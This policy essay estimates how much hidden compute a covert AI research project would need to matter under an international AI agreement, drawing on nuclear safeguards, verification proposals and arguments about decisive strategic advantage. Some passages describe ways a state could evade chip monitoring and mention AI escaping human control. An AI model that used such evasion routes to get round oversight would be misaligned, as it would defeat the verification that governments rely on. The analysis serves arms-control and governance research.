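# How large a hidden automated AI research project would have to be to matter strategically

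## What a hidden AI research project would need, and how its size is measured

A hidden AI research project is AI development that a state or company conceals from the other parties to an agreement limiting such work. Concern about these projects has grown because AI systems now do part of the research, so a project that used to need a large scientific staff may come to need mostly chips, electricity and a building. No inspectorate can account for every chip, so two powers that agree to limit AI development need some idea of how large a violation can be before it affects the balance of power between them or the danger to everyone.

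The question is topical in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable such systems become, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. The US and China have meanwhile opened a dialogue meant to exchange testing methods and share warnings of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

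None of this amounts to a treaty. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary reported an agreement on human control over military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But preparation for a firmer agreement has begun. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. The think tank IFP wants the US–China dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on this research. Amodei holds that any deal with an authoritarian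 government must address secret non-compliance (NDTV Profit, *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*). Estimating how much secret non-compliance a deal could survive requires a unit of measurement.

The size of a hidden AI project is measured by its computing power, or compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why inspectors would count compute rather than people, data or ideas. The most capable systems require a great deal of it. It sits in large data centres that draw a lot of power, so outsiders may be able to detect it. Suppliers can withhold hardware, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Engineers can measure compute in operations per second. Few firms control it, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

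### What the chips do

AI research uses compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. In a typical experiment, a researcher with an idea for a better training method trains one small model with it and another without it, then compares the two. Many ideas fail, and some that work on a small model stop working on a large one, so a research group runs many experiments. In the final training run, the developer applies the methods that worked to one very large model over several months. Inference means running finished models. It includes serving customers, but the part that matters for a hidden project is running AI systems that write code, design experiments and read the results.

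*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimates how a leading developer would divide its compute among these uses. It lists synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to train on) separately. Generating this data uses inference hardware, but its purpose is training.

| Share of a leading developer's compute (Dean) | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
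| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls these shares a best guess and not an informed forecast, and the last column assumes the scenario's very fast progress, but the reasoning behind it is still useful. Once AI systems supply the research labour, labour becomes plentiful and opportunities to test ideas become scarce. Dean's imagined company therefore multiplies its spending on experiments but holds the share for AI researchers at 6%, because additional ones would only wait for the same test hardware.

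On the 2026 shares, a commercial company uses 28% of its hardware to serve customers. A hidden project has no customers, so 72 of its chips can do the research work of 100 in a commercial company. It would probably run short of capacity for experiments long before it ran short of researchers.

Dean's forecast estimates how many copies of a model could run on 1,000 purpose-built inference chips of a kind he expected in 2027. Together, the chips equal the processing performance of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. The model has ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At four bits each, they fill 5 terabytes of a chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. After a reserve for other purposes, the remaining 11 terabytes hold the working data of about 440 copies at once. The 1,000 chips can therefore run 440,000 copies, each producing about 45 tokens (word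 fragments) a second. The operator can also run fewer copies at higher speed. With the model spread over groups of ten chips, and only ten copies to a group, the same hardware runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Total output then drops from roughly 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

These chips have the same processing performance as H100s but twice the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth limits inference, so a project with ordinary hardware would do worse. Even a tenth of 440,000 would be a very large research staff, if the model could do research at all.

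### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A developer's progress depends on both its chips and its algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. Efficiency rises as researchers find better training methods, cleaner data and better model designs.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is measured relative to the methods of a chosen starting date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, and a year later its researchers can reach the same ability with a quarter as many. Algorithmic efficiency has then risen fourfold. If the developer now spends 10²⁷ operations using the new methods, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁷, the number of operations the old methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. Multiplying the two is a simplification, because a method may help large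 training runs more than small ones, or the reverse.

A hidden project with 100,000 chips and methods four times as efficient as its rivals' would match 400,000 chips running the rivals' methods. Inspectors may be able to count the chips, but they have no comparable way to measure the advantage in methods, which exists as code and know-how. The hidden project can also read whatever the declared developers (those whose data centres and work the parties know about) publish, and may steal what they don't. As methods improve, a fixed stock of chips yields more capability every year, both for the hidden project and for everyone else, so it matters whether a threshold is a fixed amount or a share of what the declared developers have.

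### From chips to operations

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, or H100e. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers. It never keeps that up, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Dean assumes that developers get 30% to 40% of the theoretical speed, depending on the calculation. At 40%, over the 31.5 million seconds in a year:

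10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²² FLOP per H100 per year.

A hundred thousand H100s therefore yield about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. At 30% utilisation, the total falls by a quarter. Dean estimated that OpenAI's 2024 computing budget was consistent with one large pre-training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he equated to 100,000 H100s running for four months.

The definition of the H100e varies slightly between sources. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, defines it by 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations a second (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Dean converts chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The two approaches agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. A chip that gains nothing from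 shorter numbers counts for half as much on an 8-bit scale as on a 16-bit one, which could matter for a state that relies on unusual or older hardware.

Converting H100e back into FLOP can cause a larger error, because the result depends on numerical precision. The same 100,000 chips deliver 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations a year at 16 bits and about 2.5 × 10²⁷ at 8 bits, though the project is no bigger. Dean's forecast for an early-2027 training run appears both as 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and as 4 × 10²⁸ at the lower precision. A limit written in FLOP would be ambiguous by a factor of two unless it specified the precision.

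### How much of the research AI systems already do

Automation helps a hidden project only as far as AI systems can do research, and most of the evidence on that comes from the companies that sell these systems. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In a post the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

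Both figures are self-reported, and no outsider has audited either definition. The jump from 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of scoring, but "leading" a piece of work is far short of deciding what the work should be. The output figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but more code is not the same as more progress. The paper also says of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

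Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in September from the economics of the process: the feedback loops, in which AI speeds up research and the research yields better AI, are not yet self-sustaining. Amodei took a similar position in November, arguing that AI cannot yet build its own successor, "but it may be capable of it in ..." (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the critical blog Tech Trenches). He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

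Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check such promises. The company moved the start of its next big training run from November to January, but no outsider saw the original date and none will see the new one. This objection applies much more strongly to a project that, unlike Anthropic, neither announces its plans nor publishes essays about them.

For now, a hidden project would still need people to choose the problems and judge the results. Any of them could report the project, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its four routes to verification. That route becomes less useful as automation advances, because a project with fewer researchers has fewer people who might talk, though it would still need chips and a power supply.

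### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. The leading independent developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had under 4 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based mainly on the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed.

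The same documentation can be used to convert chip counts into power use. An H100 with its share of the server and networking draws about 1.45 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws 2.09 kilowatts but does the work of about two and a half H100s, so it needs only 0.83 kilowatts per H100e. The table below applies these figures and Dean's forecast of $20,000 as the total cost of owning one H100e in 2026 to projects of three sizes. The power figures exclude cooling.

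| Project size | FLOP per year (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | Share of chips running at end of 2025 | Relative to OpenAI at end of 2025 | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 0.06% | 0.6% | 8–15 MW | $0.2 billion |
| 100,000 H100e | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 0.6% | 6% | 83–145 MW | $2 billion |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 6% | 57% | 830–1,450 MW | $20 billion |

A major power could afford a project of any of these sizes, and a public count of the world's chips would not reveal the smaller ones. The gap between chips sold and chips running is 4 million H100e, enough for forty projects of 100,000 H100e each, and that figure rests on a guess about delivery times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of capacity, so it would miss chips that a state made through another firm. Finding a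 hidden project requires records of individual chips or evidence from the site itself.

World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. If that pace held through 2026, about 53 million H100e would be running by the end of the year. Dean's forecast from April 2025 was lower, at 40 million, though his figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's. At the 3.3-fold pace, the 100,000 chips that made up 0.6% of the running stock at the end of 2025 would make up about 0.2% a year later.

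## How arms control and draft AI agreements decide which violations matter

Governments have limited weapons under imperfect inspection for decades, so they have had to decide how much cheating they can tolerate. Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of a fixed amount of material, about enough for one bomb. American officials judging treaties with the Soviet Union asked whether they would discover a violation early enough to cancel its military effect. Recent proposals for AI agreements set limits on chips and computing operations, for reasons that draw on both ideas.

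### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. It plans inspections around a "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

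These figures include the material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing, and they differ from the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces them to a 1967 United Nations document and to a panel of experts who assumed a state was building its first bomb. The panel submitted its numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The 2022 glossary still lists 8 kg and 25 kg as the values in use.

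The quantity is larger for material that needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon. The IAEA looks for 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%, and for 10 tonnes of natural uranium metal. A state that diverts such material must still enrich it, which takes time. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal weapon components. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary sets a matching goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

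| Diverted material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

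The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly. Where the agency has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may accept longer detection goals.

Inspectors use the significant quantity in two checks. Once per accounting period, usually a year, they check that no significant quantity has gone missing, which is meant to catch a state that removes a little at a time. They also make more frequent visits to catch a state that takes a whole significant quantity at once. Olli Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's inspections, writes that in practice the agency gives more weight to accounting for quantities than to timely detection.

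Neither check gives certainty. When inspectors plan their sampling of material accounts, they choose a probability of detecting a diversion. In 2001, the IAEA used 90% as its "high" level and 20% as its "low" one. Inspectors also try to keep false alarms to 5% or less, since each one starts an investigation.

Nuclear material accounting covers only material that inspectors know about. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were found in some states under full safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to judge each state as a whole, and in 1997 member states adopted a protocol that widened its access to information and sites. Its analysts now map "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. One path might begin with spent fuel from a declared reactor and end with secret conversion at an unknown location.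 The agency kept the same significant quantity but began to look for it beyond declared plants. A search for hidden AI projects would have to look beyond declared sites from the start, because a project at an undeclared site leaves no gap in the accounts of the declared ones.

### The dispute over eight kilograms

In August 1994, Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the agency to cut its quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They argued that how to build a bomb with less material had been public knowledge for years, so inspectors could no longer assume a clumsy first attempt. They also objected to the allowance for processing losses, because a state can recover much of the lost material. Because a state can divert material from several plants, they wanted the limit well below the amount needed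 for one weapon.

They illustrated the effect with a factory that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg sticks in the equipment annually, and the operators can measure this residue only to within 10%. It takes five years for the residue to reach 75 kg and the measurement error to reach 7.5 kg, close to the 8 kg that would seriously worry an inspector. If the limit were 1 kg, the error would exceed it within the first year, and the agency would have to ask the factory to shut down and clean out its pipes. A smaller significant quantity requires better measurements and more interruptions, even at plants where nobody is cheating.

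The agency's reply was mostly about that burden. Its head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud, wrote that repeated reviews had covered the mass of material, its isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and had produced too little reason to change the values. He added that detection is a continuum, since inspectors have some chance of noticing the diversion of any amount. The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had long known the estimates were too high, but that member states set them. The agency spent $68 million a year on inspections, and he thought lower limits could easily double that.

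Outside experts disagreed about the right number. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, favoured a cut to 4 kg of plutonium or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed any new standard because it was not clear that terrorists could build what trained designers could. A nuclear fuel company official suspected that the real aim was to shut down the reprocessing industry.

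Kyd's admission largely settles the technical argument in the critics' favour, because 8 kg of plutonium is more than a capable state needs for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, warns against reading the figure as a minimum and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it assumes a different adversary. But he also estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small. The 8 kg figure has survived because governments will pay for inspections at that level. A limit on hidden computing power would come under the same budget pressure, and negotiators could choose a number that inspectors can afford to check.

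Cochran also criticized the detection goals. A state can shape plutonium metal into components in 7 to 10 days, a range he considers realistic based on the record of the Hiroshima bomb, yet the goal for detecting a diversion is a month. He considers even a month too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must report to their board and the board to the UN Security Council. He adds that tight budgets and reluctant member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require. The safeguards may still deter a government that fears exposure, but other governments would have little time to stop one that is not deterred.

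### Detecting a violation in time to respond

The United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Ronald Reagan, made this test familiar in 1988, when the Senate was considering the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, explains that the Reagan administration had already replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with the stricter "effective" verification, which in practice meant more on-site inspection.

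A simple calculation shows how the test works. Suppose a state secretly adds *g* warheads a month. Its rival needs *D* months to notice and another *R* months to respond, by building weapons of its own or dispersing those it has. When the response takes effect, the cheater has gained *g* × (*D* + *R*) warheads. The treaty passes the test if

*g* × (*D* + *R*) < *S*,

where *S* is the number that would change the military balance. At ten warheads a month, with a year to notice and eighteen months to respond, the cheater gains 300. A rival with thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, could probably absorb that. A rival with 200 on land might face a disarming first strike. The violation is the same size in both cases, but *S* depends on what the other side has.

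Faster inspection and faster response are interchangeable here. A state that can rearm in six months can tolerate slower detection than one that needs three years, and a state with large reserves can tolerate both slower detection and slower rearmament. The IAEA's standard doesn't allow this trade-off because it fixes *S* at about one bomb's worth of material, ties *D* to the conversion time, and omits *R*.

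The two standards suit different dangers. A first nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so 8 kg of plutonium matters in any country that has no weapons, whereas one more warhead changes very little between two large nuclear powers. A hidden AI project could pose either kind of danger. If it built a system that could cause a catastrophe on its own, other countries' AI programmes would offer little protection, however large they were, so a fixed quantity would be the better guide. If the fear is that one country will overtake another, a given number of hidden chips matters less the more chips the other country has.

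Nitze's test has a weakness that the fixed quantity avoids: someone has to decide what counts as militarily significant. The foreword to Allan Krass's book on verification, written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that quarrels about verification within governments often conceal quarrels about whether arms control is desirable. Officials can call the same violation significant or trivial depending on whether they want to keep the treaty. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but Americans could still dispute whether it had any military importance.

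The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties separately defines a "material breach" as a violation that affects the object and purpose of an agreement. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and American arms control experts, contrasts these breaches with lesser violations, such as mistakes by field commanders who do not know a treaty's details. The Commission also judges that the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. In the inequality above, *R* has often been very large even after inspectors did their work.

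Treaties also set limits on things inspectors can see. The Heritage Foundation points out that the US–Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers because satellites could in theory spot them, while counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused. Launchers were an imperfect measure of warheads, since one missile could carry several. Chips are a similarly imperfect measure of AI capability, since better methods get more out of each chip.

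### Sixteen chips

The strictest detailed proposal for an AI agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades.

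The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department could afford.

The training limits and the chip limit fit together, as the table shows for chips working at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

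| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The largest cluster that could legally go unmonitored would need five years to complete a run of the prohibited size, or two and a half years at 8-bit precision. But it could pass the lower limit, above which runs need approval, in less than three weeks, so the approval requirement for medium-sized runs would depend partly on the honesty of people with small clusters.

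Scher and colleagues defend the low limits mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous system. A limit set too high could lead to catastrophe, while one set too low would only sacrifice some benefits. They add that several capable models of 2025 were only slightly above the proposed ban's threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They also expect methods and data to improve before any agreement takes effect, so training with 10²⁴ FLOP could by then produce a much more capable model than it could when they wrote. The parties could revise the limits later.

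The large OpenAI run that Dean thought possible on the company's 2024 budget, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 300 times the ban's threshold. The proposal would prohibit new training at scales that leading companies reached years ago, but people could keep using existing models. A reader who thinks catastrophe unlikely will find this far too strict. The argument depends on the premise that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and the evidence offered for a probability that high consists largely of surveys and public statements by experts.

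Scher and colleagues propose measures to deal with governments that sign an agreement and then cheat. Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would track every new chip from the factory, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored sites. If they found a violation, the other parties could start with sanctions and escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

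Some critics would not search for existing chips, because new production will soon dwarf them. The paper responds that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just from their share of the total. This treats hidden chips as the IAEA treats plutonium, which makes sense if the main danger is a machine that escapes human control. It is less convincing if the concern is the balance between states, because a hidden stock matters less to that balance as the declared stock grows.

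The paper lists covert state projects among the ways the agreement might fail and says it is hard to predict whether the safeguards would succeed. It judges that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build them once they understood what was at stake. If existing chips survive, a government that openly abandons the agreement could move quickly, whereas destroying the chips and the factories might force it to spend a decade or more rebuilding. The paper keeps the chips because people want to use the AI they already have, and it is "optimistic" that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough. Nitze's test would also require an estimate of how long detection and response would take, compared with how long a secret project would need.

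Part of the plan does cover the research inside such a project. It would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check compliance by interviewing the people able to do it, estimated in the plan at thousands or tens of thousands. Where medium-sized training was allowed, developers could use only approved methods, so any new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Interviews, like whistleblowing, would reveal less about a largely automated project. The plan calls for the halt to begin before AI systems capable of such automation exist. Once one does, according to the plan, governments would have to control the running of AI models as well as their training, with more invasive measures than it contains. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude already leads suggests that the time left to begin the halt before then is shrinking.

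### Thousands of chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper most of whose authors are at the research organisation RAND, concerns the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for four months would deliver about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the threshold in the MIRI ban.

The gap between 16 chips and thousands exists because the rules have different purposes. MIRI wants to stop progress, while Baker, Kulp and their co-authors want governments to be able to check rules on leading models, such as a requirement that developers test each model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Such models need large clusters, so inspectors can leave small clusters alone. The authors consider this an advantage because it protects ordinary research and limits the power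 that inspection gives governments.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three need considerable research before they could stop a determined state from getting around them. The other three are available sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

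At declared data centres, inspectors would confirm that operators used their chips as reported. A separate task is to establish that no one has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips that could serve the same purpose. Devices that intercept data cover only the machines they are attached to, so staff and intelligence agencies matter more in this search. Baker, Kulp and their co-authors also separate compliance from safety. Even if inspectors proved that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, someone would still have to show that the number was low enough to be safe. The paper leaves that calculation to others, so "thousands of chips" describes what the proposed system would oversee, not how large a violation a treaty could survive.

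### Why the limit for declaring chips is so low

A rule that clusters above 16 H100s must be in monitored facilities includes a safety margin, so a cluster of 17 would not necessarily endanger anyone. Nuclear safeguards have a similar margin. The IAEA looks for the loss of kilograms, but a state under full safeguards has to request an exemption even for the grams of plutonium or enriched uranium in a measuring instrument. The duty to declare therefore begins at amounts thousands of times smaller than those inspectors treat as significant.

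One reason for the margin is that a government could combine many small, legal clusters. Suppose a hidden project needs 100,000 H100e to matter. If the rules exempted clusters of up to 10,000, a government could reach that total with ten legal sites. With a limit of 16, it would need 6,250 sites, all with staff and network connections, and the slow links between them would hamper any large training run. A government that wanted a useful cluster would have to exceed the limit so clearly that the discovery of a single site would expose the violation.

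A low limit also makes violations easier to prove. If an inspector finds 2,000 undeclared chips outside a monitored facility, their presence there is a violation, whatever they were computing. Without such a rule, the inspector would have to prove that the owner was training a forbidden model and not, for example, forecasting the weather, and the owner could delete the files needed to prove it. Setting the limit below the size thought to be dangerous also allows for counting errors and for the possibility that the dangerous size is smaller than believed.

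Starting monitoring at 16 H100s will produce many violations that do not matter. For example, someone will buy 24 chips for a laboratory and forget to file the paperwork. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every such case as a crisis, but if they ignored them all, a government could pass off a real project as a paperwork error. The parties therefore need a second, much higher threshold for deciding when a hidden stock of chips justifies an emergency response.

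### Where the comparison with plutonium breaks down

The significant quantity has lasted for decades because the physics behind it does not change. Critics wanted to cut it to one-eighth, and both sides could base their arguments on weapons the United States had built and tested. For AI, no physical constant marks where a model becomes dangerous. The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious guess, and leading companies have probably exceeded it several hundredfold without producing the superintelligence it is meant to prevent. The true threshold could be far higher or depend on something other than training compute.

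Chips also differ from plutonium in that a cluster's total operations grow every day it runs, so even a small cluster can eventually reach any fixed total. Eight kilograms of plutonium remain 8 kg however long a state keeps them. A limit on chips is therefore of little use unless the parties also have some idea of how long a project could remain hidden.

A state can also steal a finished model by copying it. Unlike a theft of plutonium, this leaves no gap in the owner's accounts, because the original stays in place. The state also avoids having to do the training run itself. In the agency's terms, this is like starting a nuclear weapons project with metal while inspectors are still monitoring ore.

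Gas centrifuges use much less power and space than the older diffusion plants, so a secret enrichment plant is now harder to find, as Cochran notes. But a bomb still takes the same amount of uranium, so inspectors know what amount to look for. Better AI methods, by contrast, reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls to a third each year. On that assumption, a project that needs 80 H100s to reach the level of the MIRI ban within a year would need 27 a year later and 9 the year after that. It would fit within the 16-chip limit after about eighteen months.

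This is why the MIRI plan bans research. If declared developers stop improving their methods, the number of chips inspectors must look for stays roughly constant. But a hidden project would ignore the ban, and if its AI systems could find better methods themselves, it would need fewer chips each year while the limit stayed at 16.

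## Three thresholds, each stated in absolute terms and relative to the frontier

The number of hidden chips that would justify an emergency response depends on what a project could do with them. It might catch up with the declared developers. It might find methods so much better than theirs that its government gains a decisive lead, an advantage so large and lasting that rivals could not stop it from getting its way. Or it might train a dangerous successor, a new model able to cause catastrophic harm or to carry on AI research without people.

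Catching up and gaining a decisive lead are relative thresholds. Both compare the hidden project with the frontier, meaning the most capable systems that the declared developers have at the time, so the compute a project needs changes whenever the frontier moves. Building a dangerous successor is an absolute threshold, because a model that could help a terrorist group make a lethal virus could do so regardless of what other models existed.

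Writers tend to choose the threshold that fits the danger they worry about most. Scher and colleagues fear a loss of human control and use an absolute threshold. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney asks when China would expect an American superintelligence to overpower it. He sees no fixed level of capability at which that happens. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, China probably keeps its position.

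*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two reasons why a state might sabotage a foreign AI project: the rival could gain a strategic advantage, or it could build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Governments may well fear both, and an intelligence agency that discovered a hidden data centre would have to assess both risks.

### What makes a lead decisive

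Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination", a definition that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes in full. People who favour racing for AI seldom use the term; Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority".

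World domination is a demanding standard, especially against strong opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

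The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is the obvious test case. In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs before the Soviets recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42, had decent air defences, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. We can't know who was right, but the monopoly lasted four years without giving the United States control over the Soviet Union, so even a large lead in one weapon may not be decisive if its holder is unwilling to use it.

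Today, a state seeking domination would also face other countries' nuclear weapons. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power before that power noticed. Governments can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and an attack on the missiles might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state win, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win while suffering almost no harm. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose cities.

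### How long a lead must last

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one group could pull decisively ahead even if AI progress was fairly gradual. When he restated the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he suggested that for much of history a 30-year technological lead was too short to conquer the world, but that it has probably been long enough since the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution would reduce it to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are reasonably common.

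The review then explains that Kokotajlo no longer accepted his own argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 120 secret discoveries and its rivals make 10 a month, they need a year to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals need about five weeks, and the company would need 1,200 secret discoveries to keep its one-year lead. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway with a strong wind behind both. The first car may gain some distance, but the number of seconds between them shrinks.

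A hidden project would depend heavily on research published by the declared developers. That research helps both sides, so the project's lead consists only of what it discovers alone, and the declared developers will rediscover those things sooner as their own research accelerates. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A hidden project would probably have a far smaller share.

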